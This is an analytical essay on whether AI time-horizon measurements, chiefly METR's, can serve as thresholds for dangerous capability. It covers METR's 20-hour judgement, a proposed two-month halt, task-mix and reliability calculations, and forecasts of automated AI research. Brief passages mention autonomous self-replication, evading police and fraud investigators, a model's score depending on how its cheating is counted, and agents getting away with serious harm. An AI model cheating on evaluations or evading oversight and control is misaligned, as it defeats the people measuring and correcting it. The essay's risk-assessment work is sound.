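The choice of expert should depend on the danger. A model copying itself across the internet would have to work on machines it had never seen, so an outsider's time is the natural measure. In automated AI research, the model would replace researchers who know their own code very well, so a threshold measured in outsiders' hours would make the model seem closer to replacing them than it is.

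The difference probably shrinks as tasks get longer, because an outsider only has to learn the code once. Kwa and colleagues similarly point out that new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so a model that could handle month-long tasks might also be able to learn a job's background knowledge.

### METR's 20-hour judgement

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max connects task length in hours to danger more directly than Anthropic's checkpoint did. METR examined whether OpenAI's models might pose a danger within six months, either by replicating autonomously or by setting off an explosion in capabilities, for instance by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast.

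METR began with the model's measured horizon and the past growth of horizons at OpenAI. To be cautious, it assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. It then ran many simulations and took the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded, a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, and it judged a 20-hour horizon too low for either danger.

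This judgement is useful for ruling out a danger, but not for identifying where the danger begins. METR was prepared to call 20 hours low-risk, but the report does not give a higher figure at which a company should stop.

METR's reasons concerned reliability and human checking more than the number itself. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a simple video game by playing it. METR estimated that, in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Making researchers ten times as fast would therefore require an AI whose work people hardly had to check. Independent survival would also require great reliability, because the model would have to evade the police and fraud investigators.

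METR supported this with a small practical test. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it two programming projects that METR estimated would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each project failed.

The judgement also depended on how AI agents behaved in 2025. METR had seen them solve hour-long coding problems but make disastrous mistakes when trying to stock a vending machine. It therefore treated the measured horizon as a rough upper limit on what a model could do in the real world. If later models become as dependable in the real world as on the test, a 20-hour horizon will be more worrying than it was in 2025.

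Models quickly approached this level. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. That is above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as a bad case for OpenAI's models. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), so the model could be above or below 20 hours.

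METR has since put less emphasis on task length when assessing danger. Its web page from late 2026, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, proposes examining incidents inside AI companies, whether the companies' agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. The page does not specify a task length, in hours, that would cause concern.

### A halt at two months

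The May 2026 forum essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a halt at a definite limit, a task length of two months. The author wants an independent body to decide when a model has passed it. The figure comes from an estimate of how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that would be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The author concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

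The derivation converts a researcher's output into a length of time, but two tasks that take equally long can require very different abilities. METR's tasks come with a goal and are scored automatically, while a researcher may spend much of the two months finding a question worth answering. Many papers also have several authors, so the total work behind an accepted paper may be well over two months.

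"Two months" is also ambiguous, because it can mean working time or calendar time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, which makes two months 334 hours, or about 350 for someone who works 40 hours every week. Two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours. Working hours fit both METR's method and the reasoning about the paper, since the researcher doesn't work around the clock.

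The essay's forecast fits calendar hours better. Its author expects horizons to double about every 3.5 months and estimates that this leaves roughly two years to prepare. In two years, a horizon would double almost seven times, growing about 116-fold. To reach 334 hours by then, it would have to start at about 3 hours, far below Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more. To reach 1,460 calendar hours, it would have to start at about 12.6 hours. The two-year estimate may be loose, but the two readings lead to quite different dates.

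At the essay's rate, going from 16 hours to 334 takes 4.4 doublings, or about 15 months, and going from 16 hours to 1,460 takes 6.5 doublings, or about 23 months. If the count starts in May 2026, a model would reach the limit in August 2027 on the first reading and in April 2028 on the second. A company that planned for the later date could be eight months late with its safeguards.

The doubling time matters at least as much. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. It estimated 196 days for the whole period since 2019, for which it had to combine old and new measurements.

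| Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to 334 hours (working time) | Time from 16 hours to 1,460 hours (calendar time) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 13 months | 19 months |
| 3.5 months (forum essay) | 15 months | 23 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 19 months | 28 months |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 28 months | 42 months |

All these periods would be shorter if the true starting point was above 16 hours, which is possible because METR's figure was a minimum. A policy could at least avoid confusion about units by setting the limit at "334 expert-hours" instead of "two months".

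### The case for using hours

A time horizon puts very different models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). Most individual tests saturate long before covering such a range. With a time horizon, evaluators can add harder tasks and still report the result in the same unit.

A threshold that names a task length also shows how far a model is from reaching it. If the limit is 334 hours and a model's horizon is 16 hours, a board can see the large gap and check at the next release how much of it remains. Under a role threshold such as AI R&D-4, the board learns only that the model can't yet replace a researcher, which could be true of a very weak model or one that lacks only a single skill.

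People outside the company can make the measurement too. METR publishes its analysis code and data, and it has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. An outsider could not easily test whether a model can do the job of a junior researcher at Anthropic, because that requires detailed knowledge of what those researchers do.

Outside testing is less independent when the model is new. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's statements about how the model was trained and did not verify them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR wrote that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

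A steady trend also gives companies time to prepare. Suppose a company needs seven months to build the safeguards for a limit of 334 hours. If horizons double every 3.5 months, they will grow fourfold in that time, so the company should start work when its best model reaches about 84 hours. Planning this way for a role threshold would be much harder, since nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be a quarter of the way to replacing a researcher.

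Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in the horizon of any particular model, because if METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long but the rate of growth will hardly change. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the date at which models reach a given length would move by only 3.3 doubling times, or about a year at the essay's rate. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's own horizon, and a tenfold error could easily lead it to the wrong decision.

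Forecasts also go wrong when the trend changes. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for when a model would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours), but said it could happen in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026 and doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around May 2027, two years before the central estimate.

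## Converting a job into task lengths and back

Anthropic converted a task length into a conclusion about a job when it used the 2-8 hour checkpoint to rule out its two research thresholds. Forecasters have attempted the harder reverse conversion, estimating the length of tasks a model would have to handle to take over a given job. For AI research coding, their estimates range from tasks of six weeks to tasks of ten years.

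### Ruling out a job with shorter tasks

Anthropic's inference works in only one direction, because a model that can't do short tasks can't do a junior researcher's job, but one that can do them may still not be able to do the job. The job also includes projects that last for weeks, and a model might do every afternoon's work well but be unable to complete such a project.

Failing a set of tasks shows that a model can't do a job only if the job requires those tasks. Anthropic's "wide range" of software engineering tasks could include building web pages, which many AI researchers never do. A model that was bad at building web pages but very good at writing training code might miss the checkpoint and still be able to do the research job.

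People fail tasks too, including about half of their attempts at METR's longer ones. A model that fails a third of its 2-8 hour tasks may be no worse than the person it would replace, so a model should fail the checkpoint only if its results are clearly worse than a junior researcher's.

The inference is weaker for AI R&D-5, Anthropic's acceleration threshold. Under human direction, a model could speed up research by doing millions of ten-minute tasks very well and still fail at tasks that take several hours. Anthropic apparently considered this unlikely enough to use one checkpoint for both thresholds.

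Once models succeed at 2-8 hour tasks, the checkpoint can't rule out that they could replace a human worker. A developer could use longer tasks instead, because a model that can't finish a three-week project can't replace somebody whose job includes such projects. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate how much of the job the model can do.

### A job as a mix of task lengths

One way to make that estimate is to divide the job's hours among tasks of different lengths, find the model's chance of success at each length, and add up the results. METR's logistic curve gives the chances. It can be written as

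p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length in expert-hours, h is the model's 50% horizon and k is the steepness that appeared earlier as β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope is roughly 0.6 for each doubling of task length, which corresponds to a k of about 0.87.

Consider a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the minimum METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Then k = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or about 0.85. In an invented job, a worker spends 40% of her hours on 2-hour tasks, 35% on 12-hour tasks and 25% on 120-hour projects.

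| Part of the job | Share of her hours | Model's chance of success | Share of her hours the model could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hour tasks | 40% | 85% | 34% |
| 12-hour tasks | 35% | 56% | 20% |
| 120-hour projects | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Whole job | 100% | | 58% |

The result would look better as a share of tasks than as a share of hours. In 1,000 hours, about six months of work, she would do 200 of the short tasks, 29 of the medium ones and two projects. The model would succeed at about 81% of these tasks, but the ones it completed would account for only 58% of the hours. A company may therefore report that its model can do four-fifths of a researcher's tasks when it can do little more than half the work.

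A longer horizon raises the share quickly at first and then very slowly. The next table keeps the same job and the same k.

| 50% horizon | Share of the job's hours the model could do alone |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 58% |
| 160 hours | 85% |
| 334 hours (two working months) | 90% |
| 890 hours | 95% |
| 6,800 hours (3.4 working years) | 99% |

Increasing the model's horizon tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, still leaves 15% of the job's hours to a person, so the model would not "fully automate" the job. A model at the two-month limit proposed in the forum essay would leave 10%. Raising the share of hours automated from 95% to 99% requires a horizon more than seven times as long, even though the job's longest project takes only 120 hours, because the success rate on METR's curve approaches 100% slowly. A model with a horizon of 890 hours still fails at about 16% of 120-hour projects.

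A company can also get more from the same model by reorganising the work. If someone splits each project into ten 12-hour pieces and checks each piece before the next one begins, the model's chance of success on that part of the job rises from 15% to 56%, and the total rises from 58% to 68%. This assumes the pieces are no harder than other 12-hour tasks and that splitting the project takes no time, but in a research project, deciding what the pieces should be is often a large part of the work.

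Someone also has to check the model's work to find the failures. Suppose that checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work, a figure METR considered too low for at least some kinds of code. The worker would then spend 10% of her old hours checking everything and 42% redoing what failed, so the model would save her a little under half her time. If the projects were split up, it would save her 58%. Even if the model never failed, she would still spend 10% of her old hours checking, unless she trusted it enough to stop.

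A note by one of the METR method's main authors gives a further reason for caution (METR, 2026). If a model's horizon doubles, a person may have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The example does not account for this, since it counts an hour of failed work as one hour for a person to redo.

### How reliable the work has to be

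A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs. A company that wants to leave work unsupervised needs to know the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, which is much shorter than the model's 50% horizon.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord assumed that a model runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by the time a human would take. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life. A model with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one, because it would have to get through two eight-hour stretches without failing.

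Under this assumption, the horizon for any success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

The drop is even larger in METR's measurements. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas under Ord's model they should be about three times shorter. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is nearly eleven times shorter. The method may partly explain that ratio. METR explains that it fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to short and long tasks together, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can appear to get worse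 at short ones.

A job also requires many successes in a row. The person in the example does about 33 two-hour tasks a month. The model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 85% of them, so if its failures were independent, it would have a 0.5% chance of getting through a month without a failure. With a 160-hour horizon, it would succeed at 98% of them and have a 45% chance. People also make mistakes every month, but they notice many of them and ask for help when they are stuck. The success rate a model needs therefore depends a lot on whether it can do the same.

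Nobody can measure a 99% horizon directly with current tests. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very diverse tasks for each band of task lengths, with well under 1% of the tasks broken or wrongly marked. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The alternative is to extend a curve far beyond the data, but the result then depends on which curve is used. For the model with a 16-hour horizon, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, compared with 14 minutes under Ord's constant risk. A Weibull curve, another standard way to describe failures over time, gives about 2 minutes if it passes through the same 50% and 80% points. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the Weibull and METR curves at 99% when both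 are fitted to METR's data. Both fit about equally well, so he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord wrote that second piece in February 2026 to withdraw his assumption of constant risk. Weibull curves fitted to METR's results showed that the risk of failure fell as tasks went on, for every model. Models were therefore more likely than he had thought to succeed at tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less likely to succeed at shorter ones. The risk fell even faster for humans, so a person would do better on long projects than a model with the same 50% horizon.

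Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot show that models make fewer mistakes later in a task. The same curves, on which risk appears to fall as tasks get longer, can arise if the risk is constant within each task but some tasks are harder than others. For example, a model with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest would complete about 25% of ten-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. If all tasks had the same constant risk, that 25% would imply 6% at twenty hours. The model would actually complete 12.5%, because nearly all the tasks it can still complete at ten hours are easier ones.

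Running a model several times on the same task provides some of the missing information. Its results should vary from run to run if tasks of a given length are all equally hard, but mostly agree if some are easy for it and others nearly impossible. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, when about 60% would be expected if each run had varied independently. He uses such agreement to derive a test of whether the risk rises or falls. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models are evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both findings also rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that a long task behaves like a shorter one that simply continues.

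Because runs tend to agree, running a failed task again will help less than it would if the runs were independent. But a manager who learned which tasks in the example job the model reliably gets right could delegate those with much less checking.

Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task avoid the problem of mixed difficulty, but their results conflict. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant risk of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the other eight, the model was almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The decline was steepest on a code-like task in which one wrong early edit spoiled every later step.

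*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports, from 23,392 runs of ten models, that reliability falls faster than a constant risk of failure predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. At constant risk, it should have succeeded at 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded at 22%. The averages across all ten models don't support the claim as well. Success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the same calculation predicts about 34%.

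Splitting up a project should help a lot if the risk of failure rises as mistakes pile up, because each piece starts afresh from checked work. If the risk falls as the model learns its way around the project, each fresh start loses some of that learning, and the gain from 58% to 68% in the example could be an overestimate.

### Weak steps and bundles of tasks

Adding up hours also assumes that successful work keeps its value when another part of the job goes wrong, which is often false. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a kind of production in which one bad step can ruin the product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His model multiplies the qualities of the steps to get the value of the product. If a product takes ten steps and each reaches 99% of full quality, the product has about 90% of its full value. If one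 step reaches only 50% and the other nine stay at 99%, the value drops to about 46%.

In research, a mistake in one step can waste the work done in the others. A team that tests the wrong idea wastes its work even if its code is flawless, and misreading the results can waste the whole experiment. An AI that did nine-tenths of a research job very well and the remaining tenth badly might produce very little of value unless a person did that tenth.

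*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor as saying that when machines make some steps of a job cheaper or more reliable, the value of "the remaining human links" goes up. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can then concentrate on the tasks that are left. A researcher who divides 40 hours equally among ten tasks has four hours for each. If AI takes over eight of them, she has 20 hours for each of the other two and will probably do them better. Her pay can rise even though machines now do most of what she used to do.

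Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when the tasks in a job depend on one another, adding up the automatable ones overstates how many workers will lose their jobs. The 58% in the example is such a sum. It is a reasonable estimate of the hours a model could take over, but a much weaker indication of whether the company could do without the person.

They also find that automation can come in jumps while the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task may not be profitable until the company can automate several together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism for such jumps, treating a job as a sequence of steps. A data scientist might define a question, fetch data, build an analysis, draft a report and present it. If AI does the middle three in a row, she only has to check the report, not each step.

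Whether that saves her time depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose each check takes an hour, the AI's own time costs almost nothing, and it redoes failed work until it passes. If each of the three steps succeeds half the time, checking them separately takes six hours on average. Checking only at the end takes eight, because all three steps succeed one time in eight. At 90% per step, separate checks take 3.3 hours and a single check at the end takes 1.4. The single check becomes faster once the success rate per step exceeds about 58%. An improvement from 55% to 60% could therefore prompt a company to reorganise the work, while an improvement from 40% to 45% would not.

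The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues compared occupations in which AI could help with a similar share of the steps. AI did substantially fewer of those steps when they were scattered through the work than when they were grouped together. Two jobs with the same mix of task lengths can thus differ in how much of the work a model takes over. A researcher who makes a small decision after every hour of coding is harder to replace than one who makes all her decisions on Monday, even if both code for the same number of hours.

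Automation also creates new work. Once AI performs most of a job, people typically handle exceptions, validate results and supervise, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). An AI must do this work too before it has fully automated the job. The company may have no economic reason to automate the job fully, since, as *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, it can choose how much of a task to automate and keep a person where human judgement adds the most.

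The remaining work can also move to other people. A company could give the 42% of hours left over in the example to its senior researchers and stop hiring juniors. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that in theory a firm can keep its most expert job and eliminate the less expert role that used to include the automated task. But as EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues, the remaining tasks can also expand and new ones can appear, so automating tasks doesn't steadily shrink a job.

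### Published estimates for AI coders

The best-known conversions come from forecasts of when AI will take over the coding in AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated the horizon that a "superhuman coder" would need, defined as an AI that could do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company would also have to be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't include choosing what to work on.

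Both forecasters stated their answers as 80% horizons on METR's tasks. Eli Lifland's central estimate was 10 years, about 80 times Nikola Jurkovic's 1.5 months. For real work tasks, timed by the best people with strong incentives, Lifland's figure was 6 months. Most of his 10 years was therefore an allowance for the differences between METR's tests and actual work, because he expected a model to need a much longer horizon on tidy, self-contained tasks before it could manage six-month tasks in real work.

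A later milestone is the "automated coder" of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one. He cited "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which Anthropic had released in February.

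| Forecaster and milestone | Required 80% horizon | In working hours | Forecaster's 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, superhuman coder (April 2025) | 1.5 months | 250 | 16 to 4,000 hours |
| Lifland, superhuman coder (April 2025) | 10 years | 20,000 | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder (before April 2026) | 3 years | 6,000 | |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder (April 2026) | 1 year | 2,000 | |

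Kokotajlo based his change on how useful one model seemed, not on a calculation from task lengths. The revision is reasonable, because a model that does surprisingly well in practice suggests that the gap between the tests and real work is smaller than he had assumed. But it also shows that the requirement can change by a factor of three within a few months. If a company had written the three-year figure into its policy, it would have had a threshold that Kokotajlo himself no longer believed was right.

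This change alone shifts his forecast by only about six months, because three years is 1.6 doublings longer than one year and he now assumes a doubling time of four months. His central date for the automated coder moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months.

A one-year requirement roughly agrees with the invented job. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as in the example, a model with an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours has a 50% horizon of about 10,300 hours and could do about 99% of the job's hours alone. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because a job with longer projects or a flatter curve would give a different answer. Still, the example shows that a requirement of a year or more is not absurd for a job whose longest task takes three weeks.

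The automated coder milestone also differs slightly from full replacement, because a company could prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI even if humans still did some steps better. But if the AI couldn't do one essential step at all, laying off the engineers would stop the work, as in O-ring production. The milestone therefore requires an AI that can do every essential part of software engineering passably. It doesn't require skill at choosing research questions, so a model could reach it and remain below AI R&D-4.

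Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that AI research might start to speed up substantially at a much shorter horizon of about a month. In the example job, a 50% horizon of one month would leave roughly 15% of the hours to a person. That could greatly increase what each researcher gets done, even though the job would be far from fully automated.

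### Why the estimates differ so widely

Part of the disagreement comes from extending METR's curve. The earlier table used a k of 0.85 and put the 50% horizon needed for 99% of the example job at 3.4 working years. Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a k of about 0.58. With that value, success rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, and the required horizon grows to about 58,000 hours, or 29 working years. At a horizon of 16 hours, the two curves give nearly the same share of the job, 58% and 56%, so testing the models of 2026 does little to show which curve is right.

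Forecasters also have to decide what success rate a job requires. Requiring 80% at every task length may be stricter than what employers expect of people, who often fail at long projects. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this reason that horizons at a fixed success rate understate how fast models are approaching human level. Its author compared models with METR's human results and estimated that models would match people during 2026. The comparison probably underestimates people. METR explains that its human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and a company's own staff, who know the code and have colleagues to ask, should do better.

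Lifland's 10-year figure expresses the whole gap between tests and work as extra task length. In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic instead kept the required task length at about one month and listed the other obstacles separately, including large codebases, vague instructions and the need for greater speed at lower cost. They measured each obstacle in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for task length and about 24 months for everything else combined, so he attributed less than half of the distance between a model that had mastered a research benchmark and a superhuman coder to task length.

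Nobody can settle these questions by testing, because no one has a set of year-long tasks. It also isn't clear what such a test would involve. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require working with others. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job with no feedback. METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, and concludes that "there is no right answer".

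Large differences in the required horizon can still produce similar dates. In April 2025, Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements differed 80-fold, yet both got a central date of 2027 from the method that extends METR's trend. If horizons double every 4.5 months, the 6.3 doublings that separate the two requirements take more than two years. But both forecasters saw a substantial chance that growth would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Starting from the 15-minute horizon of March 2025, it would then take about 29 months to reach a horizon of 1.5 months and 37 months to reach one of 10 years, a difference of only 8 months.

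The forecast therefore depends heavily on the acceleration, and there is little evidence about it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model on this point. Changing one of that model's 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to set that parameter, and prefers to start from estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work.

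According to METR, converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require recording how long people spend prompting a model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks of many lengths and models with different horizons. Screen recordings or logs from coding tools could provide this data, which success rates on a test don't include. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two methods of forecasting coding automation, one based on the measured benefit to researchers and one on AI companies' revenue.

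## The breadth, judgement and collaboration that task length leaves out

METR's tasks differ from a researcher's job in more than length. Nearly all of them involve software, each has a clear goal and a way to score the result, and a model can complete them without talking to anyone. A job requires breadth (the ability to do many kinds of work) and judgement about what is worth doing and when it is finished. Most jobs also require collaboration with people who share a history and sometimes change their minds. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks.

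### Work outside software

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons in different fields, mostly by applying its logistic curve to published scores on existing benchmarks. Leading models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites or desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast as in software, which put computer use about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

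A remote researcher also has to use websites and desktop programs. If a model's horizon were fifty times shorter for that work than for software, a 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to only 19 minutes. But METR's comparison used models from March 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since. The developers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools could fix inaccurate clicks without making a model better at planning.

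In some fields, a duration threshold would make little sense because longer tasks are not much harder for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Treating this as a 1,000-minute horizon in policy would greatly overstate what the model could do, because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it.

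Success also varies a lot within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers, found that, without help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of these differences may be due to task length, since checking a training run is probably quicker than writing code to run a finished model. Still, one of the lowest rates was for a kind of programming, so a model's horizon on a general software test may not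 apply even to the software part of a research job.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on a broader range of paid work. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model did so in 83%.

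Patwardhan and colleagues describe progress on GDPval as roughly linear, which is compatible with METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. On METR's average curve, each doubling of the horizon raises the success rate on a fixed set of tasks by about 15 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. So regular doublings would produce fairly steady gains on a test like GDPval until scores approached 100%.

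*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and video production. Half the projects had taken the freelancers more than about 11.5 hours, and the average was nearly 29. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. That score is more than a year old, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

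Length alone doesn't explain why AI did so much better on GDPval than on the freelance projects in the same season. On METR's average curve, a model that succeeded at 48% of seven-hour tasks would succeed at about 21% of 29-hour ones. The freelance projects also required unfamiliar file types and many parts that had to fit together, and a client may reject a whole project over one bad part. The tests also define passing differently. Even so, a company that knew only the number of hours would have badly overestimated how many freelance projects an AI could finish.

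Breadth across occupations matters less for a threshold about AI research than for one about the whole economy, since an AI can speed up machine learning without being able to design a house. The relevant gaps are those within the research job. Full replacement depends on the tasks in that job that AI does worst, and a time horizon averaged over software problems can hide poor performance on them.

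### Deciding when a result is good enough

A researcher has to decide what evidence would answer a question and recognise when the answer is good enough. A model that only has to satisfy an automatic scorer can skip much of this.

In August 2025, METR compared automatic scores with the opinions of the people who maintain the software, using 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to add to the project. The code often did its main job but lacked proper tests or documentation, or didn't follow the project's conventions. METR estimated that a person would need a little under half an hour on average to fix a solution that had passed, so the model's work was useful but unfinished even when it passed the tests.

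In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test based on real software problems. After allowing for the fact that maintainers also reject some acceptable human work, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. A model that could respond might get much more of its work accepted.

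Research involves more open decisions than fixing software. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could answer a research question without being shown how. The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other proposed a way to detect when the tabular data given to a model had changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

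The agent handled nearly all the technical work by itself. It repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran it. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 project collaborators had expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors still clearly rejected both papers. They gave the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on data for tables 1 out of 6, for poorly motivated experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agent had begun with reasonable ideas, some close to the authors' own early approaches, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. On the persona question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tables question, it considered six approaches, rejected all of them within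 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it still had more than 100 hours left.

An AI reviewer read the agent's drafts over about fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never started again with a better experiment. The reviewer may not have had good judgement either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

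A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the original software caused the failures. But two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclosed. They released the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check their interpretation.

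The experiment is weaker evidence about a beginner's job. The original papers had four and seven authors, who worked on them for months, and many new researchers would fail to produce a conference paper in six days. The rejections therefore show fairly clearly that the agent couldn't replace a whole research staff, as Anthropic's current threshold requires, but they don't show that it fell below AI R&D-4. The authors also gave the agent its questions, so the experiment didn't test whether it could choose a good one.

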